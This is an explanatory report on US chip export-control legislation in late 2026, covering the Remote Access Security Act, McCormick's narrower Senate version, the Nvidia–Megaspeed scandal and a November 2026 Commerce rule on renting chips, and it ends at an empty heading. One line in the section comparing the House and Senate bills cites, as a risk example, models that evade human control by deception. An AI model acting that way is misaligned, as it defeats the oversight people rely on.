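# US chip export-control bills around the December 2026 Jensen Huang hearing, including the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) and the MATCH Act

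## How US chip export controls work, and why Congress wants to change them

The United States uses export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A 2018 law authorizes the controls, but the Commerce Department sets most of the details through regulations it can revise. In late 2026, Congress was considering four bills that would change this arrangement: the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

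Most of these chips come from Nvidia, the California company whose processors train and run many of the world's large AI models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying for permission to sell more chips to China. In November 2026 he lost his job and got it back within eleven days, in a scandal involving a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips. He testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Members of Congress had introduced all four bills before that hearing.

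### The law, the agency and the licence

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the government control exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. These include AI chips, since the same processor can run a shopping site's chatbot or help design a weapon. President Trump signed ECRA in August 2018 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress often attaches other measures to that bill because it passes every year, and supporters of the new chip proposals are trying to attach theirs to it.

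ECRA gives the government the power to draw up a list of controlled items, prohibit unauthorised shipments and require licences, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The law itself contains no list of forbidden chips. BIS is the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the export rules. A licence is its permission for a specific controlled sale, transfer or service. The seller applies, and BIS decides with other government departments.

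Whether an exporter gets a license depends heavily on which review policy applies to the chip. Under a "presumption of denial," officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case review," they weigh each application on its merits. Moving a chip from the first policy to the second can open a market without any change in the law, and BIS made this move for one class of chips in January 2026.

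The rules apply to a chip long after it leaves the factory. An export sends an item out of the United States, as when Nvidia ships a chip from California to a customer in Shenzhen. A re-export sends a controlled item from one foreign country to another, as when a dealer in Malaysia ships a server full of Nvidia chips to China. An in-country transfer changes an item's user or use within one foreign country, as when a data centre in Singapore sells its chips to a Chinese company's office across town. Each of these can need a licence, even when no American takes part in the deal.

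Many AI chips are made in Taiwan and never pass through the United States on their way to a buyer. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese factory that uses American design software and machines to make an AI processor may therefore need a US licence to ship it to China.

BIS can also restrict exports to particular buyers through the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence. On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the listing covers all items subject to the US export regulations, and officials will review licence applications under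 a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, meaning the movement of a legally exported chip to a buyer or country not allowed to have it, but did not find that diversion had occurred.

Critics said the Megaspeed listing was too narrow. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* that the Commerce Department had left out the foreign direct product provision, which would have kept the company from obtaining additional foreign-made hardware, such as lower-end graphics cards and high-bandwidth memory. Megaspeed still needs a licence for Nvidia's latest chips.

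Export, re-export and transfer all involve something moving or changing hands. But a Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet and train a model on chips in Malaysia, or even in the United States, without the chips leaving their owner's data centre. BIS restricted part of this business with a new rule on 19 November 2026, and RASA would add remote access to ECRA itself.

### What China could legally buy in late 2026

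The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China in 2022. The policy loosened after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds, which he called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the offer did not include the newer Blackwell generation.

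BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. Case-by-case review now applies to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out and that fall under two limits. A chip's "total processing performance" must be below 21,000. This is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads and writes its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

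According to the manufacturers' published specifications, an H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, and has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Both figures are well within the limits. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also gives as an example, scores about 20,900 and narrowly qualifies. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip for data centres, scores about 36,000 and has a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. It exceeds both limits, so it stays under the presumption of denial.

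Qualifying chips come with a long list of conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the applicant to certify, with supporting data, that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and factories will not divert capacity from them to make chips for China;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States (a company that had supplied 100,000 chips at home could send at most 50,000);
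- the sale breaks none of the existing bans on particular users and uses, including military ones;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment, usually by sampling, to confirm that the chips are what the seller says they are.

The applicant must also provide a list of remote users located in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or owned by companies based there. So BIS was already concerned about rented access in January, but only for chips exported to China under this policy.

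The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to H200s sent to China directly from another country, and to sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. In practice, an H200 made in Taiwan has to be shipped to the United States and pass its test before going to China, which allows the US government to collect its 25%.

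In July 2026, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that a growing number of buyers had US licences but deliveries were negligible. This was partly because China requires its own import licences. The first limited deliveries under those licences arrived only in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

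On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In late 2026 a Chinese company could still legally buy an H200 if both governments approved, but Nvidia had no plans to send any.

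### The Nvidia scandal

Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, became managing director of Megaspeed in 2023, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*. The company was an official Nvidia cloud partner, which gave it priority access to chips. A joint statement by the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department gives the official chronology. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. On 8 November 2026, Jensen Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and he resigned on 12 November. He later described his affair with Alice Huang to Congress. The board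 unanimously reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump had urged it to, and Nvidia said that a committee of independent directors would finish its own investigation. News organisations reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang was working for Chinese intelligence, but this remains an allegation. Beijing denied it, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that his department had reached no conclusion, according to Reuters' *US Justice Department has not concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy* (2026). Illegal diversion by Megaspeed is also unproven, and the company has denied wrongdoing, as Faisal (2026) noted in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. On 6 December, Blanche said that investigators had not found evidence of crimes by Nvidia or Jensen Huang, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Justice Department probes Alice Huang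 over Foreign Agents Registration Act*.

### Why Congress wants to legislate

One reason is distrust of the Commerce Department. ECRA lets BIS issue rules like the January one without first asking for public comment, and that rule took effect the day it was published. The bar on Blackwell is a similar licensing policy, so BIS could lift it just as quickly. Lawmakers who want the bar to last have to write it into law.

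Reports about how BIS uses its discretion have added to the suspicion. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in (summarised in Stanciuc 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*).

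The administration disputes this account. The Justice and Commerce departments said they issued their joint statement to correct inaccurate reporting, and they credited Commerce with first spotting Megaspeed. But they did not say when the Justice Department took over or mention the lawyer, so the statement does not show whether there was a pause. Nvidia says it talks to Commerce officials to answer questions and ask for guidance. Legislators from both parties have accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to enforce the controls properly, and Democrats opened an inquiry in November into Nvidia's influence over his department.

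Smuggling is the other large complaint. The Department of Justice says that, under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged seventeen defendants in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the real trade is far bigger. Its 4 December article, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China.

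Some of the evidence Nanos and colleagues use is public. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Such a gap can arise because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears only in the Chinese figure. A smuggler might use the same route. The trade category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence, so Nanos and colleagues also looked at prices. Servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware. They put the total value of these shipments at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

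This seems like decent evidence that expensive AI servers reached China through Southeast Asia, but weaker evidence for the total. Customs figures do not show which chip is inside a server or what licence covered the sale, and the 1.5-gigawatt estimate draws on private sources that outsiders cannot check. Sending a Blackwell chip to China without a licence is already illegal, so a stricter ban would not by itself stop smuggling. Catching the people who do it requires some way of knowing where the chips are.

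Much of the renting, however, has been legal. Nanos and colleagues pointed out that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The same article named RASA and MATCH as upcoming legislation. MATCH concerns chipmaking equipment, where the problem is that companies in allied countries can sell China machines and repairs that American firms cannot.

| Bill | Gap it addresses | Lead sponsors | Bill numbers |
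|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act (RASA) | ECRA covers chips that move or change hands, while Chinese companies can rent chips that stay where they are | Rep. Mike Lawler (Republican, New York) | H.R. 2683 |
| MATCH Act | Toolmakers in allied countries can sell and service chipmaking equipment in China that US firms cannot | Rep. Michael Baumgartner (Republican, Washington) | Not given here |
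| AI OVERWATCH Act | BIS can loosen the limits on chips for China without a vote in Congress | Rep. Brian Mast (Republican, Florida) | H.R. 6875 |
| Chip Security Act | Sellers and BIS have no dependable way to tell where a chip is after export | Sen. Tom Cotton (Republican, Arkansas); Rep. Bill Huizenga (Republican, Michigan) | S. 1705; H.R. 3447 |

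## The Remote Access Security Act: treating rented computing as an export

ECRA already controls exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and the Remote Access Security Act would add remote access. BIS could then require a licence before a foreign customer uses a controlled chip over the internet, even if the chip never moves. The House of Representatives passed the bill, H.R. 2683, in January 2026. Senator Dave McCormick is the lead sponsor of a narrower Senate bill with the same name, S. 3519, and has also backed remote-access language in the annual defence bill.

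### Why renting a chip does not count as exporting it

When a data centre in Malaysia rents out a processor, the customer sends it data and instructions and gets back results, such as a trained AI model. BIS considered this kind of business in an advisory opinion in January 2009, when cloud computing was fairly new. It concluded that supplying computing capacity is a service and not an export, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. The exception is when the provider also sends the customer controlled software or technology.

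Chinese companies now rent computing power on a scale that nobody had in mind in 2009. By March 2026, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia on about 500 Blackwell systems containing some 36,000 B200 chips, according to a Reuters report cited by the Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls. The project was to cost more than $2.5 billion. If Nvidia applied for a license to ship those chips to ByteDance in China, US officials would review the application under a presumption of denial.

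Supporters of the bill differ slightly on how large the gap in current law is. Senator Dave McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on American chips remotely (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Representative Gabe Amo, who led the House debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that US laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access (*Congressional Record*, 2026).

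Amo's version is closer to the truth. ECRA already lets the government control American help for foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services. In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud company if it knows the company will use them to train models for Chinese customers for such purposes. BIS can also attach conditions when it licenses the chips themselves, as it did for H200s in January 2026, and it issued its November 2026 rule on rented chips under the existing law. But BIS lacks a clear power over the rental itself. A company that already has its chips and does not plan to move them has generally had no reason to seek BIS's approval.

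Amo also blamed President Trump for part of the gap. The Biden administration had tried to limit remote access with its AI Diffusion Rule, which rationed advanced chips by country, but Trump rescinded it. Amo said that as of January 2026 there were no "clear or consistent safeguards" against adversaries using American chips remotely.

### What the House bill would change

The version that the House passed, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, consists mostly of insertions into ten sections of ECRA. The definition of remote access matters most. For an activity to count, it has to meet all of these conditions:

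- The user is a "foreign person", which can mean a company as well as an individual. The bill names no countries, so a Canadian university qualifies as much as a Chinese laboratory.
- The user reaches an item "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". In ECRA an item can be a good, a piece of software or technology, so this goes well beyond AI chips. It includes ordinary American servers that normally need no export licence.
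- The user connects through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than the item's physical location.
- The access is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent".
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

The Secretary's determination is the main limit on the bill's reach. Until the Secretary makes one, someone in Paris who logs in to a rented American server is not engaged in "remote access" as the bill defines it. But "could pose" is a fairly low standard, and the bill does not specify what evidence the Secretary needs. It is also unclear whether one determination could cover a whole class of chips and users or only a particular case.

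The word "negligent" could matter a great deal to cloud companies. Negligence means breaking a rule through lack of reasonable care, without intending to. The bill preserves the higher standard of intent required for a criminal conviction, so negligence would mainly matter in civil cases. The bill is less clear about whose negligence counts. Its definition concerns access by the foreign user, but the party most likely to be careless is the provider that failed to check who the user was.

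Most of the other amendments add remote access to existing parts of the law. These include the President's general authority, the Commerce Department's powers to prohibit transactions, restrict listed foreign parties and require licences, and the sections on enforcement and on helping companies comply. In several places the bill changes "export controls" to "controls", because the law would no longer be only about exports.

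H.R. 2683 would apply ECRA's existing penalties to remote access without changing the amounts. The civil penalty for a violation is up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the maximum for an unlicensed $50 million rental would be $100 million. A person who wilfully violates the law faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, if an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also let the government bar an offender from using controlled items remotely or providing such use to others, which could hurt a company whose business is renting out Nvidia chips more than a fine would.

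The last part of the bill would require Commerce to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee "fully and currently informed" about any remote-access rules it planned, including the risk each rule addressed and its likely effect on the economy. Commerce could brief the committees in a classified setting, and they could not veto the rules.

H.R. 2683 gives the Commerce Department "the authority to regulate", as its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House, but does not itself ban anyone from renting a chip. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) said that the measure would prohibit foreign entities from gaining remote access to controlled items without a licence, but that prohibition would apply only after the Secretary had made a determination and BIS had written a rule. Amo told the House that the bill "demands that the administration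 act", but the bill does not require the Secretary to make a determination and sets no deadline for one.

Many lawmakers want to legislate because they distrust how Commerce uses its discretion. RASA is odd among the chip bills because it would give Commerce more discretion. An administration willing to let Chinese companies rent Blackwell chips could choose not to use the new power.

### How it would work for a data centre in Malaysia

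Suppose a Chinese AI laboratory in Hangzhou wants to use 8,000 Nvidia B200 chips for three months. It cannot buy them, so it approaches a Malaysian-owned company with a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

Before the bill, most legal duties concern shipping the chips to Johor. Nvidia, or the firm that builds the servers, must follow the rules for exports to Malaysia and make sure the buyer is neither Chinese-owned nor on the Entity List. Once the chips arrive, the Malaysian company needs a licence to ship them to Hangzhou or sell them to the laboratory's local office.

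The laboratory can, however, sign a rental contract, upload its training data, train its model and download the result. Under ECRA as it stands, neither side has to apply to BIS for a licence for the rental itself, although the November 2026 rule now restricts some of this business.

If RASA became law, nothing would change for these companies on the first day. The Secretary would have to determine that use of the chips could pose a serious risk, Commerce would have to inform the two committees, and BIS would have to write a rule. Suppose that BIS then required a licence whenever a company based in China rented more than 1,000 Blackwell chips. (The number is invented, and BIS could draw the line anywhere or not draw one at all.)

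The Malaysian company would now have to find out who its customer was and who owned that customer. If the rule required providers to apply to BIS, the company would have to do so and deny this customer access to the chips until BIS answered. If BIS refused, the company would have to turn the customer away. It would also have to check its existing customers, unless BIS exempted contracts already in force.

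The laboratory would have to identify itself truthfully. If it rented through a front company in Singapore, it would be breaking the rules, and the Malaysian company might be too if it had ignored obvious warning signs. Nvidia would not need a licence for the rental, because it is neither the user nor the provider. It would still have good reason to ask its customers who rents their chips, because BIS could make asking a condition of future chip exports.

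An American rule can apply to a contract that a Malaysian company signs in Johor because the chips are still under US jurisdiction, which is also the legal basis for controlling re-exports. If the company doesn't comply, BIS can put it on the Entity List, and a data centre that cannot get new chips will not stay competitive for long.

Enforcement would still be difficult. An inspector can count the chips in a rack but cannot see who is using them. BIS would depend on the provider's records, which the provider could falsify to hide a customer.

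The definition may also exclude users who travel to the data centre. Remote access has to come from "a location other than where the item is physically located". If the laboratory flew its engineers to Johor with a suitcase of hard drives and they trained the model inside the data centre, it could argue that their access was not remote. The bill does not define "location", so the outcome might depend on whether the word means a building, a city or a country.

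### Sponsors and votes

Lawler introduced H.R. 2683 on 7 April 2025 with Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, as his co-lead. Two of its cosponsors also lead other chip bills. Bill Huizenga, an original cosponsor, leads the House version of the Chip Security Act, and Michael Baumgartner, who spoke for H.R. 2683 in the debate, is the lead sponsor of the MATCH Act. The House had passed an earlier bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), on 9 September 2024, but that Congress ended before the bill became law.

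The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended H.R. 2683 by 51 to 0 on 9 April, two days after Lawler introduced it, according to Open States. The full House took it up on 12 January 2026 under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to forty minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. It passed by 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* recorded. The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to the Banking Committee, according to BillTrack50.

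McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced S. 3519 on 17 December 2025 with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, joined them. (Representative Rich McCormick of Georgia, who cosponsored the House bill, is a different person.) Earlier in 2025, the two lead senators had filed an amendment to add RASA to the previous year's defence bill, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*, but the Act did not become law that way.

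Outside Congress, one of the bill's main supporters is FDD Action, a group that lobbies for a hawkish foreign policy. It endorsed the House and Senate versions in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In June 2026 it also publicised a coalition letter asking congressional leaders for chip provisions in the defence bill. Alexandria Paolozzi Moore of FDD Action (2026) named remote cloud access and smuggling among the ways China was trying to close the gap in AI.

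### How McCormick's version differs

Both bills would authorize Commerce to act but not require it to. But S. 3519, the Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is much narrower.

| | House bill as passed (H.R. 2683) | McCormick's bill as introduced (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including companies with an ultimate parent based there |
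| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Type of access | Any network connection | Only rented computing infrastructure |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Risk | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" through software, with examples |
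| State of mind in the definition | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | None |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |
| Reporting | Commerce informs two committees about planned rules | Commerce informs Congress and publishes a report within a year |

The limit on users would leave most of the world's cloud customers unaffected. The Senate bill counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. It also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Singapore company with a parent in Beijing is a "foreign person of concern". A Chinese start-up that had moved its headquarters and all its staff to Singapore might fall outside the definition, depending on its owners. The House version would cover that start-up regardless of who owned it.

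The limit on the type of access matters for AI companies that sell finished products. A chatbot that runs on Nvidia chips in Virginia gives its foreign users some use of those chips over the internet, and on a literal reading H.R. 2683 would cover those users once the Secretary had made a determination about the chips. McCormick's bill covers only "Infrastructure as a Service", in which a customer rents processors, storage and networks and runs software of its own choosing. That definition includes a laboratory renting chips to train a model but not a person using a chatbot.

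The largest difference may be in the risk that Commerce has to find. S. 3519 lists three kinds of risk as examples, though Commerce could rely on others: training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to build, finds and exploits security flaws automatically, or evades human control by deception; gaining access to tools designed for offensive cyber operations; and conducting surveillance designed to undermine human rights, such as with spyware. But the Senate bill's phrase "has demonstrated" seems to call for evidence of a danger that has already appeared, while the House wording would let Commerce act on one that might appear. The House bill would therefore make it easier for Commerce to target a laboratory training an ordinary commercial model.

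In the House debate, Baumgartner told his colleagues that the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and he gave the three examples above. That definition and those examples were in S. 3519, not in the text before the House, and his explanation closely followed McCormick's press release of the month before. Some members may have thought they were voting for a narrower bill than the one they passed. The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) was even broader as Lawler first introduced it. It required no finding of risk and let the Secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation.

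The defence bill could produce a third version. In July 2026 the Senate's planned package of amendments contained the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts but not RASA by name, according to a news report that Senator Banks's office reposted (*Tech*, 2026). AI OVERWATCH did cover remote access, but more narrowly. Before licensing exports of less advanced AI chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that they would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties", according to a summary from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). This condition would apply to chip sales and would not require data centres that already had the chips to get a licence.

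By December, AI OVERWATCH also targeted Chinese AI firms that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres, in language that McCormick backed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The article did not quote the language, and its description of the aim fits two possibilities. The negotiators may have copied S. 3519, which would drop the House bill's coverage of all foreign users and all items, and add the ten-year expiry and the list of dangers. Or they may have written something new to fit AI OVERWATCH, which would ban some chip sales outright, and the result could be stricter than either S. 3519 or the House bill.

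### Objections to the drafting

Twenty-two members voted against H.R. 2683, but all four who spoke in the debate supported it. The *Congressional Record* therefore contains no argument against the bill and no direct reply to one. The changes Congress made to the bill's text and the extra limits the senators chose are the clearest evidence of concern about its drafting.

The definition in the House text is too broad. It could in principle cover companies anywhere in the world that rent American servers for payroll, film editing or weather forecasts. Supporters in the House saw the discretion this allows as a strength. Huizenga praised the bill for giving every administration "authority and flexibility", and argued that if "you can't buy it", you shouldn't be able to rent it either. That principle would justify controls on renting chips that a customer is barred from buying, but it doesn't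 explain why the definition should also cover customers who could buy the same chips freely.

McCormick's office made the same comparison between buying and renting, but his bill fits that comparison more closely. The bill covers only controlled items and users tied to four countries, and McCormick said remote access should face "equivalent scrutiny" to physical possession "when national security risks are present".

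The burden on cloud providers is harder to judge, because most of it would come from rules that BIS has yet to write. FDD Action argues that closing the gap requires "know-your-customer" controls, which check a customer's identity and ownership as banks do. Neither bill contains such a requirement, though BIS could probably impose one through a licensing rule. Large cloud companies already check many of their customers, but a small provider that rents chips by the hour through resellers may not know who its final users are. The House bill's reference to negligence would give such a provider a strong reason to find out.

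McCormick's narrower bill might be harder to comply with in one respect. A provider can check whether a customer's parent company is in Beijing, but it usually cannot see whether that customer is training a translation model or one that finds security flaws. Many customers rent infrastructure on the understanding that the provider will not look. If BIS wrote the bill's examples of dangerous use into its rules, providers would have to monitor customers' work or rely on customers' promises. A rule based on who the customer is and how many chips it rents would be easier to follow, but would also cover more harmless work.

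The Senate sponsors seem to have expected such complaints. Their bill would require Commerce to tell Congress how any planned rule might affect the competitiveness of the American cloud industry. After taking public comments and holding a round table with industry, Commerce would also have to publish recommendations within a year on protecting applicants' privacy, cutting their compliance costs and speeding up licence decisions. These steps could improve the rules over time, but providers would have to comply with the first rules while Commerce was writing its report.

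The Internet Governance Project objects to the whole approach and counts RASA among five bills that would restrict American digital companies' ability to do business globally. A foreign customer who fears losing access to an American cloud service halfway through a project may choose another supplier. The House bill's wide definition makes that fear more reasonable than McCormick's bill would, at least for customers outside the four countries.

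In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced a lighter proposal, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would place little burden on honest providers, but a company that earns most of its income from one Chinese tenant has little incentive to report that tenant. The reports also would not give BIS the power to stop a rental. RASA, which Moolenaar cosponsors, would give BIS that power.

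## The November 2026 Commerce rule on rented chips, and whether such limits help

On 19 November 2026, while RASA sat in the Senate Banking Committee, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed its own limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, unless the recipient is an American company. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect at once but may change after public comments close on 19 January 2027.

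The Nvidia scandal was only one reason for the rule. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that Washington was considering limits of this kind, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the final work on the rule. But Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it on 15 November, three days after Jensen Huang resigned. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in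 overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS gave no reason for the arrangement. The White House may have lost patience with Commerce, or Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from the rule.

### Who needs a licence

RASA would let BIS control chip rentals directly. Under existing law, BIS had to regulate the chips instead, by requiring a licence to ship or reassign them for certain kinds of customer.

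Suppose the Malaysian company has not yet received the 8,000 B200 chips it wants to rent to a laboratory in Hangzhou. The firm shipping them needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will serve the laboratory. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. Nvidia and its server makers therefore cannot protect themselves by not asking who will use the chips.

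If the chips are already in Johor and in use by other customers, the Malaysian company is responsible for getting the licence. BIS treats taking on a Chinese tenant as a change in the chips' use, and so as an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. All this also applies in Osaka or Frankfurt.

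BIS treated existing contracts differently. A data centre that was already supplying a Chinese company on a large scale has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. It must have the licence by then, so it depends on BIS to decide in time. An operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would cut off its supply of new chips rather than fine it for the rental.

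The mild threat may reflect a legal difficulty. A company that imported its chips for a Chinese tenant in 2025, and still serves that tenant, has arguably not exported or transferred anything since. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, but it had not required bona fide data centre operators to stop their existing work. The law firm Morrison Foerster called BIS's new statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those statements will worry companies that had relied on BIS's advice that renting was not an export.

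The rule covers any customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (with Hong Kong), Russia or Iran. As under McCormick's bill, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is covered, but a start-up that really moved its head office to Singapore might not be. However, BIS also expects sellers and data centres to investigate any Chinese ownership or control of their customers.

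The rule also affects data centres with no Chinese customers. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore keep buying Blackwell chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one even if it wants the chips to serve a local bank. The American company still has to follow the limits on Chinese customers. BIS also threatened to penalise governments that tolerate evasion, including by restricting their exports to the United States.

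The rule also affects chip factories such as TSMC. Under an earlier rule, a factory making an advanced processor for someone else must presume that it is a restricted AI chip unless certain facts show otherwise. BIS has now left fewer ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. Without this change, a Chinese company that could neither buy nor rent Nvidia chips might have set up a design firm in a third country and ordered its own chips.

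### How many chips count as "significant"

The limits on Chinese customers apply only above 12 million units of total processing performance, the score that BIS also uses to decide which chips can go to China. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers BIS's main categories of advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Foreign products with a small share of American content are usually exempt from US export rules, but BIS removed that exemption here, so the rule would still apply to chips built into a Malaysian server.

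The number of chips needed to pass the threshold depends on the model. These figures use the manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip | Year introduced | Approximate score per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 5,000 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2023 | 15,800 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 334 |

This limit is low compared with the largest projects. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be about 108 times the limit. At that project's cost per chip, 334 B200s would cost roughly $23 million, which many companies could afford.

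A cluster just below the limit could still train a capable model. DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. An H800 has about the same score as an H200, so DeepSeek's cluster would have been nearly three times over the new limit. With about 750 H800s, the same training would have taken about five months instead of two. V3 is now old, and newer models generally need far more computing power. The limit seems low enough to hinder a leading laboratory's main training run, but a smaller company could do a lot of useful work below it.

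BIS anticipated that operators might divide a large cluster among several buildings to avoid the rule's threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to "linked data centers" together, meaning sites on a shared network that balance work and copy data as a single system. An operator may therefore have to keep its Chinese customers on separate equipment.

But a laboratory could rent 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated companies. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. Answering users' questions is easier to divide, since each site can run its own copy of a finished model. BIS could argue that the laboratory had linked the sites by spreading work across them, but each operator would see only its own 300 chips.

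### What the rule leaves open

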